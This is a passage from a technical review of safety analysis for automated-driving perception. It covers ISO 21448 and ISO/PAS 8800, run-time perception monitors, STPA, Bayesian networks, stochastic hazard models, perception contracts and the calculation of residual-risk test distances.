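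The confirmation logic makes the network's requirement much easier to meet. If the warning depended on a single image, the network could miss the sign in at most 0.02 per cent of images. This advantage depends on the misses being independent of one another. If all the misses occurred in one taxi operation in ten, the network would still meet the 10 per cent requirement, but the system would fail 500 times as often as permitted.

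Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are not independent, but argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify with realistic, correlated data. This argument holds for the system-level limit, because a test with complete approaches would reveal clustered misses. The 10 per cent figure is still not sufficient as a requirement on its own, because a network can meet it and be unsafe.

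Pai calculates that a developer needs at least 26,393 independent samples to be 99.9 per cent sure that the measured miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Twelve images of one sign in the same light are not twelve independent samples, so the developer may need nearly 26,393 separate approaches to signs. The method also leaves out false detections, which Pai notes makes the requirements too optimistic.

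### Do engineers have to know the triggering conditions?

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think this may be neither feasible nor necessary for a neural network. A detector may miss a car because of something next to it, noise, or an overall appearance that nobody can put into words. To prove that one condition caused the miss, an engineer might need a second image that differs only in that condition, which is often impossible to produce. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also find that methods for explaining neural networks' decisions do not yet help much with safety assurance in practice.

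The argument that causes are unnecessary follows from the sum over groups, which uses only the pattern's probability in each group and the group's frequency. If both are correct, the sum is correct, whether the misses in fog come from low contrast or something else. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on several premises.

One premise is that either the groups are fine enough or the test data within each group have the same mix of conditions as the road. Suppose the pattern occurs in one approach in 100 on unlit roads at night and in one in 100,000 on lit ones. If unlit roads make up 1 per cent of the night-time test data but 10 per cent of night-time driving, the measured rate for the group "night" will be about nine times too low. Splitting the group by street lighting would solve the problem, but an engineer would first have to suspect that lighting matters. Czarnecki and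 Kuwajima partly concede this when they suggest using lists of known triggering conditions to choose the groups and the test data. Their claim that engineers need not prove a cause still holds, but engineers do need good guesses about what the causes are.

Finer groups also require more data. If the pattern never occurs in n independent approaches, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 approaches without the pattern. The first set of stop-sign experiments by Vassilev and colleagues combined three levels of each of five weather and lighting parameters with four levels of occlusion, giving 972 combinations for a single sign on a single road. Testing each combination 3,000 times would take about 2.9 million approaches. Developers can accept looser limits for rare groups, which add little to the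 sum, and can fill some gaps with simulation. However, Vassilev and colleagues warn against relying on simulated data alone, and they checked their findings in a limited number of drives with a real vehicle.

The rates also have to remain valid after the tests. They can change even when the software does not, for instance when new vehicle designs appear on the road. Pai therefore treats the miss rate as constant only while the mix of inputs is stable. Retraining has a more direct effect, because it produces a new function that may make errors on different inputs. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the perception software recognised a person lying on the road only after they had retrained it with a recording of an earlier encounter. They do not report whether the retraining worsened recognition in any other scene. A developer has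 to rerun the complete set of recorded approaches after every such update, and should keep some recordings that are not used for training or for choosing between versions.

The best argument against Czarnecki and Kuwajima is that knowing why the detector fails helps engineers repair it. A rate shows how often the detector fails in fog, but not whether a better camera, more training images or a different network would help. Knowing the cause also lets engineers predict failures in conditions they have not tested. If low contrast is the problem, a grey van against a concrete wall may be as dangerous as a car in fog. Czarnecki and Kuwajima agree that causal knowledge may help with repairs and with stronger safety cases, but deny that safety depends on it.

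Sometimes the missing knowledge concerns the specification. Nolte and colleagues describe a hypothetical automated car that passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car is driving too fast to stop in time because its specification does not cover hidden areas that may contain people. Detecting visible pedestrians more reliably would not remove this danger. Once engineers know the cause, they can add hidden areas to the specification, require the car to respond to them, and label them in the training data if the software learns from data.

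### What AI changes, and what ISO/PAS 8800 covers

In that case, the same analysis finds the weakness in both hand-written and learned software, which fits the view of Nolte and colleagues that much of the difficulty comes from the open road and not from AI. For every system, developers have to describe the operational design domain, decide how the car should behave in it and watch for unforeseen situations after release. For a neural network, they also have to show that the training data cover the right conditions with the right labels.

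Under this division, grouping the conditions and estimating how often they occur are mostly ordinary systems engineering, and only measuring the pattern's probability within each group involves the network itself. Nolte and colleagues propose that engineers do the common part of the analysis once, at the level of the vehicle's behaviour, and then analyse electronic faults, functional insufficiencies and AI errors separately. They present this as a starting point and do not calculate any error rates.

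ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, covers the AI branch. Developers first derive requirements for the AI component from the safety requirements produced by the system-level analysis. They also set requirements for the quality and completeness of the data, examine what could make the component perform badly, plan measures to control its failures, and monitor its performance throughout the system's life. Czarnecki and Kuwajima see their method as supplying the first input, a maximum rate for the hazardous pattern, and ISO/PAS 8800 as guiding the work of showing that the component stays below it. Nolte and colleagues note that components that keep learning on the road may need further requirements.

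ISO published the document in 2024 as a publicly available specification, not a full international standard. Under ISO's rules, such a specification is valid for three years, in this case until 2027, and can be extended once by up to three more. ISO must then turn it into another type of document or withdraw it.

### When the rate is too high

If the estimated rate exceeds the limit, developers have to change the system under clause 8 of ISO 21448. The obvious change is to improve the detector, perhaps by adding training data for the worst groups. They then have to estimate the rates again for all groups, including those that were acceptable before.

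Developers can also make the conventional software more tolerant of misses. In the stopped-car model, increasing the planned gap between the cars from 5 to 10 metres would lengthen the shortest dangerous braking interruption from 1.97 to 2.79 seconds and raise the limit from 19 missed frames to 27. In Pai's aircraft system, accepting 5 detections out of 12 instead of 6 would raise the permitted miss rate from about 12 to about 17 per cent, but it would also make false detections more likely to produce a false warning. Neither change helps if the detector misses the object throughout the approach, so developers should know how the misses cluster before choosing either one.

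A third option is to exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain. In the invented example above, excluding fog would remove almost 90 per cent of the hazardous patterns and only 2 per cent of the approaches. But the car then has to recognise fog reliably and respond safely when it enters a fog bank at speed.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the perception system's output during the drive and raises an alarm when that output may be wrong, so that the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. Its benefit depends on how often it raises an alarm in the approaches that contain the hazardous pattern. A monitor with a high average success rate is of little use if it fails in the same conditions as the detector, such as fog.

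Aslam and colleagues use one monitor to check whether several perception models agree on the objects in a zone around the car, and another to check for scenes that differ from the training data. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed and steering angle. The design also includes a simpler fallback without AI, which groups lidar points into shapes and classifies the shapes by size.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. When the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it, the camera model reported a truck and the lidar model reported no vehicle, so the first monitor triggered an emergency stop. With two models, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one, and if both miss the same object, the monitor raises no alarm. The second monitor stopped the car for a person lying on the road. These were demonstrations without error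 rates, and the team has not yet tested the automatic switch to the fallback.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from human-readable rules. It uses the weather, road type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. A learning algorithm groups training images, picks a typical example for each group, and attaches a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect a miss". The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to varying degrees.

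The algorithm formed ten groups from 6,127 images in BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. Two of the groups predicted misses by the detector, one typified by a dark city street on a clear night and the other by a city street on an overcast day. Daytime city streets in snow counted as reliable. Salvi and colleagues excluded the two unreliable groups from the operational design domain, which left 87 per cent of the validation images. The rules are easy to read, but they describe correlations. Some city streets may produce more misses because they contain more cars, rather than because of the cloud cover.

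Salvi and colleagues also used the remaining groups to estimate a crash rate. They weighted each group's miss rate by the group's frequency, which gave about 23 per cent. They then assumed one stopped car every 500 metres and, as a deliberate simplification, that every miss leads to a crash. This implies a collision about every 2.2 kilometres. The true rate must be far lower because the tracker in their scenario tolerates several consecutive misses, but single-frame miss rates are not enough to calculate it.

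They then compared their monitor with several others on the validation images. A miss counted as hazardous if it involved a stopped car ahead. The table shows three of the monitors, with all figures as percentages of the images:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.15 | 0.23 | 43 |
| Neural network | 0.48 | 0.09 | 77 |
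| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can improve safety without making the system much less available. The results support only the claim about availability, since the monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. It had few false alarms because it rarely raised an alarm. They attribute the lack of a safety gain to having already excluded the difficult conditions, which left little to improve. The test was also small, with only about a dozen hazardous misses. On this evidence, the rules are more useful for defining the operational design domain than for protecting a car on the road.

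*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a newer monitor that uses the intermediate values computed by a lidar detector's neural network, without requiring changes to the detector. The monitor reduces each channel of these values to five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small second network then uses the statistics from four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector is missing at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

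The test of TRIM used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, another public collection of recorded drives. About 15 per cent of the frames contained a miss. The main measure is the probability that the monitor gives a frame with a miss a higher score than a frame without one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Using four frames instead of one raised this probability from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, the share of other frames that caused a false alarm fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

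At that setting, TRIM would raise an alarm in about 79 per cent of test frames, and only 18 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Picking frames at random would be correct 15 per cent of the time. A less sensitive setting that catches half of the misses still gives false alarms in 24 per cent of the frames without a miss.

The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors may explain part of this, since an object that the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later. A monitor for hazardous patterns could use this persistence, because a single alarm early in a long run of misses would give the car time to slow down. It would also have to avoid false alarms during ordinary approaches. If false alarms occurred independently in 24 per cent of frames, almost every harmless stretch of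 24 frames would contain at least one. Yatbaz and colleagues report results per frame, not per approach, so they do not show how much TRIM would reduce the rate of a hazardous pattern. They recommend it as a supporting signal within a larger safety system.

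## Other models: control structures, Bayesian networks, random processes and perception contracts

Pattern analysis traces signals back through a car's software, from the brakes to the detector. It does not include human decisions, so it would have been little help with the school bus incident in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car a wrong answer. It also needs someone to supply the hazardous behaviours it starts from. Four other kinds of model, each with its own limitations, cover some of these gaps.

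### Control structures

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be software, a driver, a remote operator or a company department.

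Next, the engineers go through the commands one by one and ask what would happen if the controller did not give the command, gave it wrongly, too early or too late, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. If the result is a hazard, they record an unsafe control action. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might act this way and record each as a loss scenario.

The TU Braunschweig study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba et al., 2023) applies system-theoretic process analysis to a level 4 car that a remote operator can also steer. It adds a step for identifying triggering conditions. In its example, the hazard is coming too close to a pedestrian, which happens when the car either fails to stop for a pedestrian in its lane or leaves its lane towards one nearby.

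The team derived 14 unsafe control actions from the commands in their diagram. In one, the motion controller gives no braking command, and one loss scenario that could explain this is a poor estimate of the car's own motion. The team identified 103 loss scenarios in total for 12 of the 14 actions. They set aside 48 of these, mainly hardware and network faults that ISO 26262 covers, and matched the other 55 with 18 triggering conditions. For example, low sun can dazzle the sensors so that the car reacts too late to a person. Some conditions could contribute to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers.

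Engineers could use such a list to group their test drives when measuring a detector's error rates. But the list contains no probabilities, so they cannot tell from it whether to do more test drives in low sun or on dirty roads.

Graubohm and colleagues also point out that STPA takes hazards as an input, although several publications present it as a way to find them. Identifying the behaviours that cause each hazard needs as much care. If the team misses a behaviour, the analysis also misses all the unsafe control actions behind it, and no later step recovers them.

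Graubohm and colleagues reject other researchers' criticism that STPA is random brainstorming, because every search for a cause starts from a specific command and a specific hazard. Their example supports this for the unsafe control actions, which come from combining commands with a fixed set of guide words. It supports this less for the triggering conditions, because they chose 18 broad ones that they thought covered the main dimensions. They concede that nobody can yet check how thorough such an analysis is, or whether it scales to a whole vehicle.

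They left out the two unsafe control actions involving the remote operator, which they thought needed a separate analysis. The Austin incident shows what that analysis could contain. The assistant is a controller, the answer acts as a command, and applying the guide word "wrongly" gives the unsafe control action, in which the assistant releases the car while the bus is still showing its signals. An engineer would then ask what the assistant could see, how the question was worded, how much time the assistant had to answer, and what training the company had given. STPA can include all of these causes, but it provides no way to estimate how often assistants make the mistake.

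Yang, Di and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex make a more ambitious proposal in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*. They divide a level 3 highway pilot into three controllers. The strategic controller decides where the trip goes and whether to abort it, the tactical controller chooses manoeuvres, and the operational controller follows the chosen path. The team wants to generate scenarios from the interactions between these controllers and a model of the surroundings, rather than supply a list of them. They say that finding all relevant scenarios would then be "no longer theoretically impossible".

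This moves the problem of the unknown scenarios in area 3 to the model of the surroundings. If that model contains no mattresses, no scenario will feature a mattress on the road. The team's preliminary results, 13 hazards and 24 control flows, cover only the strategic and operational controllers, although the team considers the tactical controller the most critical for safety. The claim about completeness is untested because the team leaves the model of the surroundings and the sorting of scenarios into the four areas to a later paper.

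Writing up a hundred scenarios for a single hazard is slow, and researchers have started to use language models for it. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that does this and tried it on STPA models from real projects. They report "a high degree of accuracy", which suggests that language models can save engineers time. But reproducing what engineers have already written is easier than finding a behaviour they forgot, and forgotten behaviours are the main danger in STPA.

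### Bayesian networks

Engineers who want probabilities usually turn to older techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each component can fail, scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. In fault tree analysis, the team combines the probabilities of basic events with AND and OR gates. ISO 21448 adapts both techniques for SOTIF.

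In the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), supervised partly at the supplier Bosch, Adee argues that failure mode analysis and fault trees assume too much for open roads. Failure mode analysis generally considers one failure at a time. A standard fault tree treats basic events as independent, allows each only two states, and assumes that a cause always produces its effect. But weather changes the road surface and its reflections together, daylight has many levels, and the same bright light may make a sensor miss a car on one occasion and not on another. Fault trees have extensions for some of this, such as factors for dependent events, but Adee finds the use of gates with conditional probabilities limited.

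A Bayesian network does not require these assumptions. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. For example, arrows might run from weather to illumination, and from both to missed detections. Multiplying the probabilities of the hazardous pattern in clear and foggy conditions by the frequency of those conditions is already a calculation in a very small Bayesian network. The network also gives the probability of a cause when an effect has been observed. With the invented figures used earlier for clear days, clear nights and fog, there is an 88 per cent probability that an approach containing the pattern took place in fog.

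In Adee's method, experts draw the network's arrows and estimate the probabilities from recorded drives. Statistical tests then pick out recorded scenes that may contain conditions the experts overlooked. Engineers examine these scenes, add any condition they confirm, and estimate the probabilities again. Adee applied the method to lidar detection of cars on a highway. The first network included weather, reflections and occlusion (one object hiding another), and the search identified traffic density as a new triggering condition.

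An invented example shows why a missing condition can be a problem. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of cars in light traffic and 10 per cent in dense traffic, whether or not they are partly hidden. In light traffic 10 per cent of the cars are partly hidden, and in dense traffic 60 per cent are. If half of all the cars are in each kind of traffic, the detector misses 8.9 per cent of the partly hidden cars and 4.5 per cent of the others. An engineer whose network lacks traffic density would conclude that occlusion doubles the miss rate. Adding a second sensor that could see round obstacles would not help, because the miss rate depends on traffic density and not on occlusion.

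A Bayesian network that includes traffic density would reveal this mistake, which pattern analysis alone would miss because it does not address causes. But the network does not prove causes either, because its arrows are partly the experts' opinion and data from ordinary driving can support several diagrams equally well.

Adee separates three kinds of uncertainty: randomness, which remains even when engineers know every probability; lack of knowledge, which shrinks as they collect data; and things nobody has thought of, such as electric scooters before they appeared on the roads. Ordinary Bayesian networks represent only the first, so Adee extends them to let analysts assign probability to a set of outcomes without knowing which will occur. For example, an analyst might assign 90 per cent to "detected", 5 per cent to "missed" and 5 per cent to "detected or missed", which puts the probability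 of a miss between 5 and 10 per cent. A further extension leaves room for outcomes that are not on the list, but someone still has to decide how much probability to give them.

The method handles rare events poorly because a network can learn little about combinations of conditions that hardly ever occur in the recordings. If the network predicts misses only in single frames, it also fails to capture patterns of misses over time. Engineers could avoid this second problem by making the complete hazardous pattern a variable in the network, so that the network gives the probability of "19 or more misses in this approach" under each set of conditions.

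### Random processes

In a third kind of model, the car moves between a few states after random intervals. The states describe both the road and the software, for example "hazard present and overlooked". Analysts specify how quickly the car leaves each state and which state comes next, then calculate the probability that it has reached the state "accident" after a given number of hours.

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel built such a model using drone recordings of vehicles driving at 100 to 130 km/h on German motorways. They counted a hazard when a vehicle would have hit the one in front within five seconds under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. On average, a hazard lasted about 4 seconds and the next began about 18 seconds after it ended, or roughly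 160 hazards an hour.

In the model, the car either perceives a hazard at once or overlooks it for a short time. An overlooked hazard leads to an accident with a probability of about 1 in 9,200, a figure the team assumed because it had no data for it. The expected number of accidents is then simply the number of hazards, multiplied by the share the car overlooks and by this probability. The table compares the published results for 9,100 hours of driving, a little over a year without a break, with this calculation:

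| Hazards overlooked | Accident probability, published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Almost 2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 8% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | More than 30% | 15% |

The last published value does not fit the other two and is probably a mistake.

Popov and colleagues set a target of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, roughly the rate for human drivers. Under their assumptions, the car could overlook a hazard every 11 hours and still meet this target. They conclude that perception can be allowed to fail more often than the car is allowed to crash, because most moments on the road are not hazardous and a failure at those times has no consequences.

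The conclusion is right, but that reason explains only a small part of the difference. The cars in the recordings were in a hazard about a fifth of the time, so harmless moments reduce the risk about fivefold. The assumption that only one overlooked hazard in 9,200 ends in an accident has a far larger effect. If one overlooked hazard in 100 ended in an accident, the car could overlook a hazard only once in 1,000 hours. Pattern analysis can help because it calculates which errors lead to a collision in a given scenario instead of assuming a figure.

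The team also found that it made no visible difference to the accident probability whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 or 3.2 seconds on average, or even ten times as long. This seems to contradict pattern analysis, because in the stopped-car example two seconds without braking can determine whether the car stops normally or crashes. But the team's model uses a fixed chance of an accident after an overlooked hazard, however long the car overlooks it, so the duration could not have affected the result. The finding is therefore not evidence that long gaps in detection are harmless.

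*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to roads with intersections. Its eight states combine whether the car is at an intersection or between two, whether it is faster or slower than 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The team estimated how quickly cars move between these states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. They counted an accident as serious if the car was in a fast state and minor if it was in a slow one.

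When the car overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in every braking state, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.1 per cent, and that of a minor one 0.12 per cent. Overlooking one in 10,000 reduced both probabilities about tenfold. The team then let perception fail in one braking state at a time, with the same failure probability each time. The failure did the most harm in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving at intersections, slow driving at intersections, and slow driving between them. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers improve perception in this order.

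The order probably depends largely on how often each situation occurs. The recordings contain 2,870 changes from fast driving to fast braking between intersections, but only two within intersections. The order also depends on considering only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. If a car hit a pedestrian at 50 km/h (about 14 m/s), the model would class the accident as minor because the speed is below the 15 m/s limit. The suggested order could therefore be badly wrong for a city with many pedestrians.

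Both studies found that the likelihood of an accident was very sensitive to failures of the driving policy, which here includes the planner and any safety monitor. In the motorway model, a policy that failed to handle one in a million correctly perceived hazards made an accident within 9,100 hours more likely than not. A good perception system overlooks very few hazards, so the policy has to handle nearly all of them, and even a tiny failure rate adds up. These results are a reason to analyse the driving policy as well as the neural network.

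The models' absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparisons. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the motorway model gives an accident probability of almost 2 per cent and the intersection model about 0.02 per cent. The models cover different roads and assume different chances that a hazard ends in an accident. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some of these chances may be impossible to measure accurately. They recommend using the models in early design to identify which numbers matter enough to measure and how to divide a permitted accident rate between components.

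### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a limit on perception errors that is strict enough to prove the whole system safe. For every true situation, it specifies a set of values that the perception system may report. If the car is 100 metres from an obstacle, the set might contain every distance from 96 to 104 metres. Engineers can prove the vehicle safe, without analysing the inside of the neural network, by showing that the real perception system always reports a value from the set and that the vehicle stays safe whichever values from the set the controller receives.

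The second condition is a matter of mathematics, but engineers can check the first only with data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, run the perception system on many sampled situations and fit a limit that contains a chosen share of its outputs. A standard inequality gives the number of samples they need:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured share and the true one, and δ is the risk that the gap is larger. With ε at 1 percentage point and δ at 0.1 per cent, n is about 34,500.

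Earlier researchers had used contracts to verify camera-based lane keeping, a lateral control task that MoSAFE does not cover. Li and colleagues applied them to a harder problem, camera-based automatic aircraft landing. A neural network finds points on the runway in the image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The approach starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point, and the aircraft must stay within a narrowing corridor.

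Their algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting conditions and tries to prove that the aircraft stays in the corridor. If the proof fails, it removes the conditions in which the position estimates are worst, fits a new limit and tries again. It found a proof after 12 rounds. The removed conditions included normal daylight combined with a sun angle at which glare hid the runway points. When the team simulated ten landings in the removed conditions, the aircraft left the corridor in eight. Developers could use such a result to define an operational design domain.

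The proof holds only while every position estimate stays within the limit, but only 92.4 per cent of the estimates in the data used to fit the contract did. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, about 400 of some 30,000 estimates fell outside the limit, an average of nearly 14 per landing. All 30 aircraft still stayed in the corridor, so the system tolerates some violations, for reasons the proof does not cover.

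Contracts and hazardous error patterns suit different errors. A contract of this kind limits the error at each moment, regardless of earlier errors. If it allowed the detector to miss the stopped car in one frame, it would allow a miss in every frame, and the automated car would never brake. The contract therefore has to forbid even a single miss, although the automated car can tolerate 18 misses. Engineers could apply the contract after the tracker, which fills short gaps in detection, but it would still have to forbid every frame without a track.

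The pattern for the stopped car has the opposite weakness, because it counts missed detections but assumes exact distances. Suppose the detector finds the car in every frame but always places it 10 metres too far away. There are no missed detections, but the planner aims for a point 5 metres beyond the rear of the stopped car, and the vehicle hits it at about 3 m/s. A contract that kept the overestimate below 5 metres would rule out this crash. Czarnecki and Kuwajima already combine the two ideas by setting a limit for errors in the speed estimate and a separate count for missed detections.

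The true situation is unknown during a drive, so the car cannot check whether its perception meets a contract. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore reverse the contract, using a neural network that takes the reported value and returns a set that should contain the true one. They tested this on a small drone that had to find and land on a pad. The true position lay outside the set in less than 0.2 per cent of the test data. A controller that accounted for the whole set landed the drone safely, while one that used only the reported position did not.

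*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. The paper's network returns a set of possible true situations, and the car acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the car ahead might be 30 to 45 metres away, the controller behaves as if the distance were 30 metres.

They tested the method in 54 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real detectors, it succeeded only in the nine clear-weather scenarios, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73 per cent) safe, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception. The team deliberately chose extreme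 weather, so the 73 per cent is not an estimate of the share of crashes the method would prevent on real roads.

Miao and colleagues trace the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true situation lay outside the predicted set. In separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2 per cent of the time. Like an average miss rate, this figure does not show how the errors cluster.

The number of failures also depended on the steering controller. All three controllers used the same detectors and the same correction, but nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another, and none with the third in its 15 bad-weather scenarios. A developer who changes the steering controller therefore has to test the correction again.

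## Residual risk: what the standard asks for and how it is calculated

Once engineers have estimated how often a detector produces a hazardous pattern, they have to decide whether that is rare enough. ISO 21448 uses three terms for this decision. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken all safety measures, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An acceptance criterion sets the limit for this risk, such as one injury per 100 million kilometres. A validation target is a measurable value that helps show that the system meets the criterion, such as a distance driven without unneeded braking. Each test method needs its own target, even though the criterion is the same for all of them.

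As Putze and colleagues point out, clause 7 requires the developer to show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users, in addition to showing that the average risk is acceptable. A car that regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs could meet a limit on injuries per kilometre and still fail this second condition.

### Reasons for accepting a risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles from which a developer may derive an acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues describe the data that most of them require:

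| Principle | Rule | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Globally at least as good (GAMAB, from the French) | The new system is no more dangerous overall than a comparable existing one | Accident statistics, or the criteria for established systems |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | An analysis of the harm prevented and the harm added |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The developer reduces the risk until further measures are no longer practicable | Feasibility studies of further measures |
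| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

The last principle comes from railway engineering. Older children and young teenagers have the lowest death rate, which the railway rule puts at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. For someone who travels 10,000 kilometres a year in an automated car, the limit is one death per billion kilometres.

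The principles can lead to different decisions about the same car. A system that saves two drivers for every cyclist it kills has a positive risk balance, even though cyclists do not benefit. ALARP can require a cheap additional sensor even if the car is already safer than human drivers. Abbaspour and colleagues write that the four principles together ensure a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or an existing system. That description fits the first principle well, but ALARP and MEM do not refer to a driver.

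An annex to the standard gives an example for emergency braking. The system may brake unnecessarily no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's drivers cover 700 billion kilometres a year and cause 100,000 such collisions, or one every 7 million kilometres. The system would then have to average at least 7 million kilometres between unnecessary braking events. Developers can multiply this distance by a safety factor and correct for collisions in which the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

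Betschinske and colleagues read the example as a positive risk balance. They note that it is too strict in that most unneeded braking does not cause a collision, and too generous in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision.

### Numbers are optional

Putze and colleagues examined the binding parts of clauses 6, 7 and 9 of the standard and found that none requires developers to quantify the residual risk. The binding statements appear only in short lists of abstract objectives, so a developer can comply with a purely qualitative judgement, for instance by having experts argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Civil aviation, by contrast, requires that a failure with catastrophic consequences occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

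However, the standard promotes the four principles as examples of quantitative criteria. Once a developer has chosen a limit, such as a maximum number of injuries per hour, they can no longer use a qualitative approach, because showing that the system meets the limit requires estimating the residual risk and everything that contributes to it.

Putze and colleagues also criticise how the standard decides which hazards need a criterion. It reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions and leaves out exposure, without giving reasons, which they consider a step back from the ratings in ISO 26262. Leaving out exposure keeps cases such as the hands-off driving feature in the analysis. But the yes-or-no question about controllability lets the developer set aside a hazard that people can "in general" control, even though it will still injure someone occasionally, and the total then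 omits that harm.

### From a limit on harm to a test distance

An annex that is informative, meaning not binding, shows how to turn a limit on harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour:

A = R × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

Here A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are, in order, the chances that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm, that nobody controls the situation, and that the outcome is severe enough to count. Dividing A by the product of the three probabilities gives the permitted R.

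The test distance follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The probability of driving a distance d without any hazardous behaviour is e^(−Rd). For 95 per cent confidence, the developer chooses d so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without an event:

d = −ln(0.05) / R, or about 3 / R

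Suppose, for example, that the criterion is one injury per 100 million kilometres, and the hazardous behaviour is a braking interruption while the car approaches a stopped vehicle. Five per cent of the interruptions occur when they can cause a collision. In half of these cases, nobody prevents the collision, and one collision in five injures someone. Multiplying 0.05, 0.5 and 0.2 gives 0.005, so the car may interrupt its braking twice per million kilometres. Testing this limit takes about 1.5 million kilometres without an interruption, whereas testing the injury criterion directly would take 300 million kilometres without an injury.

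If the car approaches a stopped car once every 10 kilometres, it makes 100,000 approaches in a million kilometres, so the limit is two interruptions per 100,000 approaches. If all of these interruptions come from missed detections, the detector may produce its hazardous pattern at that rate. To confirm this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 150,000 approaches without the pattern. Collecting them on ordinary roads would still take 1.5 million kilometres, but counting approaches instead of kilometres lets engineers also use existing recordings or staged approaches, provided that the mix of conditions matches the road.

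The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system at or beyond the permitted rate would pass by luck at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that a system that has passed is safe. Good systems also often fail this test. A car with half the permitted rate of interruptions would complete 1.5 million kilometres without one in only 22 per cent of attempts. To pass nine times out of ten, its rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

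Developers can decide beforehand to allow one event, which raises the distance to about 2.4 million kilometres. If an event makes a test fail, they may not extend it, because this gives a bad system another chance to pass. Betschinske and colleagues state that developers must start a new test, and may have to modify the system first if the event was serious enough.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues give the level in the standard's example as 67 per cent, but the factor of 4.6 they calculate for raising it to 99 per cent is consistent with a starting level of 63 per cent. At 63 per cent, the test distance in the invented case would fall to 500,000 kilometres, and a system exactly at the limit would pass the test 37 per cent of the time.

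### What the factorisation leaves out

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the annex's formula. The first is that each factor is a probability that depends only on the step before it, whereas the chance of a severe injury also depends on what the car did earlier. A car that never brakes hits harder than one that brakes late. Statistics on ordinary rear-end collisions include many drivers who braked before the impact, so if the developer takes the figure of one injury in five from them, that figure may be far too low for a detector that misses the stopped car throughout.

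The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm, as in the ice plate example. If braking interruptions and late steering were each allowed the full two per million kilometres, with the same three probabilities, the car could cause two injuries per 100 million kilometres and the developer would still consider the criterion met.

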